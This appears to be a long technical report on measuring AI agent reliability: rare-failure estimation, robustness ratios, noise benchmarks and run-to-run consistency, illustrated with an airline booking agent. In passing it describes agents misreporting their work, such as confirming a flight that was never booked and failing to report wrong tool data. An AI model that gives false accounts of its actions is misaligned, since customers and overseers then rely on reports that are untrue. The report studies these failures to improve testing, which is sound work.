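Chao1 assumes that runs are independent random samples of the agent's ordinary behaviour, so the number of paths seen only once can be used to estimate how many rare paths exist. If the tester chooses the paths, that number reflects her choices and can't support the estimate.

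Suppose she replays each of the 20 paths seen only once to check that its result holds. Now 30 paths have been seen twice and none only once. The estimate falls from 60 to 40 and coverage rises to 100%, even though she hasn't discovered anything new. If she had instead steered every run onto a different path, none would have occurred twice and the formula would divide by zero.

Continuing many runs from one snapshot distorts the counts in a similar way, because those runs all share the same beginning. The simplest fix is to compute the estimate only from a separate set of ordinary, independent runs. Steered runs can still add to the list of known paths.

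### When to stop repeating a test

AgentAssay uses another rule, the sequential probability ratio test, to decide how many times to repeat a task. This method from the 1940s checks after every run whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

Suppose the airline wants a success rate of at least 90% and considers 80% unacceptable. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of approving a bad one. The tester keeps a running score:

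- Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.693.
- The test ends with a pass at ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and with a fail at ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. One failure offsets about six successes.

Bhardwaj reports that this rule needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed 100. But the agents in that experiment succeeded every time, so the rule always stopped after 22 runs. Less clear-cut cases take more runs, about 54 on average by the standard approximation for an agent with a true success rate of 80% or 90%. (*AgentAssay* gives 34 for a similar 80% example, but its own formula gives 54.) The paper also claims a 100% saving for a version that analyses only stored runs. But as Bhardwaj points out, a changed agent has no stored runs yet, so checking whether the change made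 it worse still requires new ones.

AgentAssay releases an agent automatically only if it passes the tests and its overall coverage score is high enough. If it passes but the score is too low, a person decides. Requiring both is sensible, because the stopping rule is designed to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one and provides very little information about rare failures. After 20 successes in a row, a true failure rate of 14% is still possible at 95% confidence.

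### What 300 runs without a failure can prove

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.99%, so an airline with a million such conversations a year could still have almost 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

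*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of safety evaluations that report no failures. In one, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 0.11%.

Test runs can depend on each other without anyone noticing. Bhardwaj points out that some model providers save replies and reuse them for identical requests, so 300 runs may contain far fewer than 300 separate samples. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions tested.

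### Turning a directed search into a failure rate

Directed search makes rare conditions common, so the share of tests that fail, like DIVERT's count of failed branches, is not a failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary use / probability of the run in the tests

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

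Suppose a seat sells out during 1 in 1,000 real conversations, and the tester makes it happen in half of her test runs. She does 200 runs and 40 fail, all of them runs in which the seat sold out. She weights each failure by the real frequency of a sell-out divided by its test frequency, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated real failure rate is 40 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, whereas 20% of the test runs failed. About 100 of the runs had a sold-out seat, so 40% of those failed, and 40% of 0.001 is also 0.0004.

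The standard error is about 0.00006. Ordinary runs would need to number about 125,000 to match that relative precision.

That comparison holds only if the agent never fails when the seat stays free. The tester has about 100 runs in which it did, and all succeeded, but the true failure rate in such runs could still be 3%. A single failure among them would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would raise the overall estimate from 0.04% to 1.04%. The directed tests therefore measure the sold-seat problem precisely but barely reduce the uncertainty about the rest of the agent's behaviour.

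The same method works for the agent's own decisions, such as skipping the fare check. The probabilities come from the model, if its provider reveals them. The weight of a path is the product of the ratios for every token the model wrote. Tool results can be left out of the product as long as the tests don't change the tools, because a given call then has the same chance of each result in both settings.

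Long paths make these products unstable. If the tests make each token 1% more likely than usual, a path of 1,000 tokens becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Small differences between paths can therefore cause large differences between their weights, and a few runs may dominate the estimate.

A larger danger is a type of failure that the tests rarely produce. Suppose the airline agent can fail in two ways, each with a real probability of 0.0003. The tests raise the first probability to 0.3 but lower the second to 0.00001. In 200 runs, there is a 99.8% chance that the second failure never appears, and the estimate is then near 0.0003, half the true rate. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, the second failure appears with a weight of 30 and raises the estimate above 15%. The estimates would average out to the true rate if the tester repeated the 200 runs many times, but the tester will do them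 only once.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting takes a different approach. It divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common, estimates the chance of getting from one stage to the next, and multiplies the results. For an agent, the tester could do this with snapshots:

1. Run the airline task 100 times. In 10 runs, the customer hesitates over the fee. Save a snapshot of each.
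2. Start 100 continuations from those 10 snapshots, with fresh random seeds. In 5 of them, the seat sells before she answers. Save those too.
3. Start 100 continuations from these 5 snapshots. In 20 of them, the agent confirms the flight anyway.

The estimated rate of this failure is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. This estimate took 300 runs, most of them partial. In 300 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing at least one such failure would be 26%.

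The estimate is less precise than one from 300 independent runs, because the last 100 continuations all branch from five earlier conversations. It also excludes any failure that skips a stage, such as a false confirmation after a timeout. Unlike importance sampling, this method requires each event to happen at its natural frequency, so the simulated seats must sell about as fast as real ones.

Many failures have no obvious stages, and for these the method needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failing. At each level, a program keeps the highest-scoring runs, copies them, varies the copies and raises the threshold.

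### What the rare-event studies found

Three 2026 studies tested such methods on language models. All three measured single outputs, and none of the experiments described here involved an agent that calls tools.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used importance sampling. They adjusted a copy of the model's weights until the rare output became common, sampled from the altered copy and reweighted the results. A penalty kept the copy from drifting too far from the original, so that the importance weights stayed manageable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, both tiny and old by 2026 standards. For each event, they had an independent estimate of the true probability.

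For one family of events, whether a certain token appears in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. That figure accounts for training the altered copy. The errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. Such an estimate can distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not from 1 in 5 million.

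Reichherzer and colleagues studied a newer model, Qwen3-8B, after extra training meant to make a particular failure rarer. In their main example, the model completes a function that compares two secret codes. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can reveal part of the secret. A sample of two thousand outputs usually contained no failures, and measuring the rate directly took a few hundred thousand outputs.

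Their method, ALE, reverses the effect of the extra training. For each possible next token, it computes

log *p*_α = log *p*_base + α (log *p*_base − log *p*_trained) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the model before the extra training. Larger values push the model further in the unsafe direction. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line over part of the range, so ALE estimates the slope at one point and extends the line back to α = −1. It calculates the slope from the probabilities of the failed outputs, so it needs only one batch of labelled outputs.

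The extrapolation is sensitive to that slope. With a slope of 1.5, the estimated rate for the trained model would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 1 in 32,000, while a slope 10% steeper would give about 1 in 72,000. Even so, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan that needed no labels.

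Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same outputs. It was more accurate than extending the line for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of failure, its estimates were sometimes far off, as in the airline example with two failures, and extending the line was safer. Agents usually have many ways to fail, so importance sampling may be unreliable for them too.

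*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The models tested are very small, with one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The method varies the numbers inside the model instead of the text. It draws those numbers from an approximation of their real distribution, so any error in the approximation carries over to the estimate.

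When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the best existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The existing method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. An airline deciding whether to release an agent might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

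Applying these methods to agents would be harder. A run contains many model replies with tool results in between, so the probability ratios can grow larger. The methods from Yang and colleagues and from Reichherzer and colleagues also require the model's weights or its full token probabilities, which a team that rents a hosted model may not have.

### When nobody knows how often a condition occurs

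All the estimates for the airline depend on a seat selling out during 1 in 1,000 conversations. If that number is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated failure rate is too.

| How often a seat sells out | Failures per million conversations, if 40% of those runs fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,000 |

More test runs would make the 40% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the airline has to check its records. Suppose it finds that the seat sold out in three of 3,000 past conversations. The 95% interval for the frequency is then about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the airline should expect between 80 and 1,200 failures per million conversations. If it finds none, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the frequency, which corresponds to 400 failures per million.

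Even without records, the tester can report that the agent fails in about 40% of runs where the seat sells out. That is enough to compare two versions of the agent under this condition, or to decide that the problem needs fixing however often it occurs.

Some conditions don't have a stable frequency. A customer who learns that the agent accepts a false claim about a waived fee can repeat the claim on every booking and tell other people about it. Past conversations would then be a poor guide to how often customers will make the claim, and the agent's failure rate when they do is more useful.

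## How is robustness scored, and what do the scores show?

Robustness scores compare an agent's performance with and without a change, usually by dividing one success rate by the other. The comparison is needed because the agent may fail often even without the change. If the airline agent fails in 40% of runs where the seat sells out and 35% of ordinary runs, the sold-out seat makes little difference.

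Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use three such ratios. Acc₀ is the share of tasks the agent completes under normal conditions:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1), when tools fail

R_env = min(Acc_env / Acc₀, 1), when data formats and tool interfaces change

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1), when the request is paraphrased

An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when tools fail has a fault robustness of 0.90. An agent that drops from 40% to 36% has the same score, because the ratio is meant to separate robustness from ability. The "min" caps the ratio at 1.

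The study, by researchers at Princeton University, treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are consistency (whether repeated runs agree in outcome, path and cost), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The study keeps safety separate because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

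Outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent by this measure, whereas its pass^k would be zero.

Agent A from the earlier example, which succeeds 80% of the time on every task, has a true consistency score of 0.36. Its expected score from five runs is higher, at 0.49, because a small number of runs can agree by chance. Consistency scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

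### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026.

The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran every original task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

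| What changes | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4o writes five paraphrases per task that imitate casual typing | "pls", missing capitals, typos |
| Environment | A program renames fields and reformats data | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" |
| Tools | An injector selects each call for a fault with probability 0.2 | Timeout, server error, rate limit |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes an earlier version of this analysis, covering 14 models and 18 months of releases, which also found modest improvements.

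For most models, fault and environment robustness were close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Models differed more in how they handled paraphrases. Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Calibration (how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate) and rule-following improved noticeably in recent models. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, has a column for each robustness ratio.

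The way the score is calculated partly explains the small gain in overall reliability. Each robustness ratio makes up one-ninth of the score, so if two are already near 1 for most models, about two-ninths of the score has almost no room to rise. Higher accuracy alone also doesn't raise the ratios. If an old agent solves 40% of tasks normally and 36% when they are paraphrased, and a new one solves 80% and 72%, both have a prompt robustness of 0.90, even though the new agent solves twice as many of the paraphrased tasks.

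### Robust agents or mild faults?

A score near 1 can mean that the agent copes well or that the test was easy. Here the test seems to have been easy, at least for faults.

According to the study's pseudocode, most of the injector's faults never reach the agent. The injector selects 20% of calls for a fault, but then makes up to three attempts to let each selected call through, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent receives a fault on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105).

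An agent that makes ten tool calls per task and gives up at the first fault would still score about 0.81 if the experiment followed the pseudocode, because only about 19% of its runs would contain a fault. Without the automatic retries, 89% of its runs would contain one and it would score 0.11.

The faults were also brief and easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of them, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None was a plausible wrong value, the kind of fault that Kraishan's agents often failed to report. An agent that repeated a failed call would have about a 98% chance of getting a working reply.

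Harsher tests give very different results. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, where most faults were permanent, the faults cut the average task-completion score to 40% of its normal level, although they may have made some tasks impossible.

The environment changes were also mild, such as putting GAIA questions in lower case and adding "Please" and "Thank you". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests covered only some of the changes agents face in practice, and left out database migrations, new versions of a service and shifting document layouts. The near-ceiling scores therefore show that most of these agents tolerate brief errors and renamed fields, but provide little evidence of how they handle lasting or silent faults.

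The paraphrase results have a different weakness, because the rewording may have changed the tasks. One of the study's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase begins, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris", which gives away two steps of the reasoning. Other paraphrases could lose a detail and make a question harder. The study describes filtering out formatting debris and paraphrases shorter than ten characters, but these filters would not catch such changes.

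Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing harms performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench because a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search, while τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions. This is plausible, but GAIA also grades answers by near-exact match, so an agent that found the right fact could still fail if the paraphrase dropped an instruction about the answer's format.

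### Noise designed to do damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the changes in *AgentNoiseBench* deliberately hard. They studied logs of people using agents and chose five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise. The user noise consists of vague requests, contradictions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. The tool noise consists of failed calls, missing data, wrong data, misleading content and irrelevant data.

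They generated the noise as follows:

1. A language model rewrites a user message or tool result according to a set of instructions.
2. A strong reference agent, such as o3, attempts the task with the altered input.
3. The researchers revise the instructions to lower the reference agent's performance as much as possible, on the condition that the task stays solvable.
4. They freeze the instructions and use them for every agent in the test.

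The February 2026 preprint covers 24 models, with four runs per task. The tasks come from τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), VitaBench (whose tasks include deliveries and in-store services) and two sets of search questions. Noise lowered success rates by an average of 20.8%, apparently relative to the score without noise. The table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that six of the models completed with reasoning switched on. The ratios are calculated from these percentages.

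| Model | No noise | Tool noise | User noise | Tool ratio | User ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 56 | 78 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GLM-4.6 | 75 | 56 | 68 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 57 | 65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 31 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-Max did best without noise but fell behind GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 when the tools were noisy. o3 had the highest ratio, but GPT-5.2 completed the most tasks, which would probably matter more to a team choosing an agent for an unreliable service.

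The tool ratio on τ²-bench ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 across all the configurations tested, far below the near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton study. Differences in test severity probably explain most of the gap. Better models are unlikely to explain it, since GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies.

The exact numbers in *AgentNoiseBench* need caution, though. Its detailed tables give two different noise-free scores for the same model on the delivery tasks. Qwen3-Max without reasoning scores 27.0% in the table for user noise and 47.5% in the table for tool noise. It completed 19.8% of the tasks when tool calls failed, so the ratio is 0.73 with the lower baseline and 0.42 with the higher one. In the airline table for user noise, the scores for probing questions exactly match the noise-free scores for all 16 models, so the two sets of scores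 were probably not measured separately.

It is also unclear how well the solvability condition worked. If a customer contradicts herself, a sensible agent may carry out the wrong request. If a tool the task depends on keeps failing, even a perfect agent can't finish.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models kept less of their performance in most settings. The results in their main table are more mixed. It lists eight models with and without reasoning, and on τ²-bench, six of them kept a larger share of their score under tool noise when they reasoned.

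### Changing several things at once

The Princeton ratios cover one type of change at a time, but changes can interact. A vague request may make the airline agent do an extra lookup, and that lookup may time out. *ReliabilityBench* scores combinations with a function it calls the reliability surface:

R(*k*, ε, λ) = the average pass^k over all tasks at perturbation level ε and fault level λ

Here ε is a weighted count of the changes made to the request, and λ is roughly the share of tool calls that fail. At ε = 0.1, the changes are synonyms, reordered details and different date formats. At ε = 0.2, they also include paraphrases, irrelevant information and mid-request corrections.

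The surface can show whether two changes make each other's effects worse. If an agent keeps 90% of its performance when requests change and 90% when tools fail, it should keep about 81% when both happen, provided the effects are independent. A result of 60% would mean the combination causes failures that neither change causes alone.

The test was very small, with 20 tasks, two runs per setting, three levels of ε and two of λ. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded by late 2026. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) at ε = 0.2. Half of the 160 runs in each case also had tool faults.

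Some of the other findings rest on differences of only a few runs. *ReliabilityBench* reports that rate limits are the most damaging type of fault, but agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 77 of 80 with a mix of faults, a difference too small to support a ranking.

The published surface doesn't fit the experiment's design either. Each point should combine 20 tasks and two agent designs, which makes 40 pairs of runs. Pass^2 must therefore be a multiple of 2.5%, but the reported values include 96.88% and 84.0%. The 96.88% figure matches the success rate of single runs across both fault levels combined. The surface is useful for planning a test, but a team would have to measure its own surface.

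### What a ratio hides

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once before a change and once after it:

| | Passes after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before the change | 65 | 15 |
| Failed before the change | 15 | 5 |

The agent passes 80 tasks each time, so its robustness ratio is 1, but 15 tasks that passed the first time fail the second time, and another 15 do the reverse. If the new failures are all refunds, the airline has a problem that the ratio doesn't show.

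Reporting the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changed, is not enough on its own because outcomes also flip between identical runs. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the chance of a flip is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Agent A, which has an 80% chance of passing each task, would flip on about 32 of 100 tasks even if nothing changed, so 30 flips would not be evidence of an effect. Agent B passes the same 80 tasks every time, so all 30 flips would be due to the change.

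Testers therefore need to subtract the flips that occur between identical runs. Let D be the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. The excess flip rate is

D(original, changed) − ½ [D(original, original) + D(changed, changed)]

If the agent's chance of success on task *t* is *p*ₜ before the change and *q*ₜ after it, and the runs are independent, this equals the average of (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)². It is zero for agent A and 0.30 for agent B. Squaring gives a task that goes from certain success to certain failure much more weight than several small shifts.

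Subtracting only the flips between original runs can hide a real effect. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task before a change and always succeeds after it. An original run and a changed run disagree on 50% of tasks, but so do two original runs, so the difference is zero even though the change had a large effect. Two changed runs never disagree, so the average disagreement within the two conditions is 25%. Subtracting that average instead leaves an excess of 25 percentage points.

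Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, C_out, can be converted into the flip rate for identical runs. The flip rate is (1 − C_out)/2, multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1) to correct for having only *K* runs. For example, Agent A's expected score of 0.49 from five runs gives the true flip rate of 32%. They ran each original task five times and each of its five paraphrases once, which would also be enough to estimate an excess flip rate for wording. With only one run per paraphrase, that estimate would show how paraphrasing affects a task on average, but not which paraphrase causes the extra flips.

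### What capping the ratio does

Capping each ratio at 1 prevents a gain from paraphrasing from offsetting a loss from faults when the three ratios are averaged. But the cap can also hide problems with the test. In *AgentNoiseBench*, o3 completed 39% of delivery tasks without noise and 55% when the user drifted off topic, a ratio of 1.41. Changing the subject is unlikely to make an agent that much better, so a ratio this high should prompt the tester to look for a problem in the baseline or the tasks. If the ratio were capped at 1, the same result would look like perfect robustness.

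The cap also lowers scores slightly through chance alone. Suppose a change has no effect and the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 0.06, which is plausible for 26 tasks with five runs each. The ratio would average 1 without a cap, but because the cap counts any ratio above 1 as 1, the expected score is about 0.98. An agent whose results vary more from run to run loses more.

The cap doesn't solve the problem of flips either. It applies to the whole benchmark, so 15 gains can still cancel out 15 losses before the ratio reaches 1.

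### What a robustness report should state

A single number can't carry all this information. The table shows what a useful report would include, with invented results for the airline agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and dates | Model version, harness version and settings; changed and unchanged runs alternated on the same two days |
| Tasks | 100 rebooking tasks; a planner confirmed that each one stays solvable after the change |
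| Change | The flight-change tool times out on its first two calls, then works |
| Exposure | The agent received the timeout in 94% of changed runs; the harness does not retry by itself |
| Success rates | 80% in 500 unchanged runs, 72% in 500 changed runs |
| Ratio, uncapped | 0.90 |
| Flips | 30% between changed and unchanged runs, 20% between unchanged runs, 24% between changed runs; excess 8 points |
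| Serious failures | In 6 changed runs, the agent confirmed a flight that it had not booked |
| Not tested | Timeouts after the booking has gone through, wrong fares, two faults in one run |

The success rates also need a margin of error. In this example, the drop of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points if the 100 tasks are treated as a sample of similar tasks. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, so adding tasks would narrow the interval more than rerunning the same ones.

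## Does searching for varied behaviour conflict with run-to-run consistency?

Searching for varied behaviour mostly does not conflict with run-to-run consistency, but "consistency" can mean several things. A test may recreate the same situation every time, an agent may reach the same outcome every time, or it may take the same path every time.

| What stays the same | Airline example | Does exploration conflict with it? |
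|---|---|---|
| The test | Every run starts from the same snapshot, and the customer makes the same false claim about a waived fee | No, because a recorded branch can be both unusual and repeatable |
| The outcome | The customer pays $75 and flies on Sunday, however the conversation goes | No, because exploration looks for the runs in which this fails |
| The path | The agent always looks up the booking, checks the fare rule and then changes the flight | Sometimes |

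Runs steered toward varied behaviour can't be used to measure how much an agent's paths vary from run to run, or to estimate path coverage. A more serious conflict arises when a developer makes the agent behave more consistently to get tidier test results, because customers may still encounter paths that no longer appear in the tests.

### What a lower temperature hides

Suppose the airline agent skips the fare check in one of every five runs at its normal temperature. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely option, which is to check the fare, so the tests may show no failures. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the chance of at least one unsafe output in *k* samples as 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, where *q* is the probability that a single sampled output is unsafe. A test that inspects only the most likely output reports a risk of zero whenever that output is safe. For the airline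 agent, *q* is 0.2, so the actual chance of skipping the check for at least one of ten customers is 89%.

Running the product at temperature 0 as well would narrow the gap, but customers would still word their requests differently, and rounding differences can lead the agent to take different paths on identical requests.

Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily make a benchmark score more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total stays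 the same and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the score rises from 67% to 75% even though the model is unchanged.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested the effect on a search agent with 20 questions and five runs of each.

| Model | Distinct action sequences, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Accuracy, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
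|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |

The agents took fewer paths at temperature 0 but were no more accurate. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the older GPT-4o gained nine points in a similar test.

A setting can also hide paths by accident. Gemini 3 Pro initially gave identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, because the hosting service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top_p below 1. The top_p setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens. A tester who hadn't investigated would have reported that the agent was almost perfectly consistent.

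### Do agents that vary more make more mistakes?

Mehta's main experiment ran 200 HotpotQA questions ten times with each of the same four models at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. The agent could search for article titles, retrieve an article or give its final answer. For each question, Mehta counted the distinct action sequences in each set of ten runs. The last two columns give the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between questions with at most two sequences and those with four or more.

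| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | Gap, all questions | Gap, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Accuracy was 82–87% on the consistent questions and 41–65% on the varied ones. But the variation may not cause the mistakes, because a hard question can make an agent both try more searches and fail more often. To check this, Mehta grouped the questions by their average accuracy across all four models. The 132 questions averaging at least 80% counted as easy.

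Within the easy group, the gap shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude, which answered over 90% of these questions correctly whether or not its paths varied. GPT-5 had only eight varied questions in this group and Claude had nine, so their figures are very uncertain. Gemini and Llama had more, and their remaining gaps suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between variation and accuracy.

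The size of the remaining gap is hard to interpret. Questions in the easy group still vary in difficulty, which would inflate the gap. But each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty score, so a model can't do very badly on a question that counts as easy, which would shrink the gap. Measuring difficulty only from the other three models would avoid the second problem. When Mehta controlled for difficulty as a continuous score instead of grouping questions, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

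These findings don't show that forcing an agent onto fewer paths would make it more accurate, and the temperature test gives no sign that it would. Variation seems more useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, accuracy for Llama, Claude and GPT-5 rose from 74–82% to about 88%, but the agents answered only 54–62% of the questions. Taking a majority vote instead raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. If a developer removes the variation, the runs will agree even when the answer is wrong, so disagreement can no longer serve as a warning.

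Agreement between runs was a weak sign of correctness for Gemini, whose unanimous answers were right only 73% of the time. Agents can be consistently wrong, especially on hard questions. On the 36 hardest questions, models took at most two paths in 61 cases, and the checker marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. A single annotator judged that about 30% of those 52 answers were correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The rest were wrong answers that the model gave repeatedly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, reports a similar case in which the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense task.

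Without an answer key, repeating the task won't expose such an error, but checking a metamorphic relation might. Consistency isn't a sign of ability either, since the Princeton study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### When varied paths help, and when they cost

Many tasks have several good solutions. The airline agent can check seats before or after the fare rule, and a test that requires one order will fail runs that served the customer well. Variation can also help an agent recover from a bad start. In 69 cases, a model took four or more paths across ten runs on one of Mehta's hardest questions, and in 27 of these at least one run found the right answer.

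Variation between runs helps only if there is a way to recognise a correct run. A coding agent can make several attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but an airline agent acts on a real booking the first time. Anthropic therefore recommends pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, for agents that customers rely on every time.

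Stable paths make costs easier to predict. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive runs of a coding problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the expensive runs tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed by a factor of 30 in tokens. In its own experiment, reducing a full task specification to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so clearer instructions may save money without hiding any behaviour.

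But predictable paths can be long. Mehta found that, on 50 coding tasks, Claude's number of steps varied least relative to its average, but Claude averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 only about 11.

Stable paths are also easier to audit, because a reviewer can learn what a normal run looks like and spot departures from it. However, *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can handle one task the same way on every run and still handle other tasks quite differently. A reviewer who knows how the airline agent handles refunds may still know little about how it handles rebookings.

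For many agents, a sensible compromise is to require only the steps that matter and let the rest of the path vary. The airline, for example, could require a fare check before any flight change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse et al., 2026) describes a test for this kind of requirement in an agent that investigates cloud failures. The agent must look at the system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because different cloud services produce similar errors and the logs alone can lead it to the wrong cause.

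### How to divide 60 runs

Suppose a tester can afford 60 runs of the airline task. She could run 60 variants once each, or 12 variants five times each. With *n* variants and *T* runs of each, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average success rate as

Var = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

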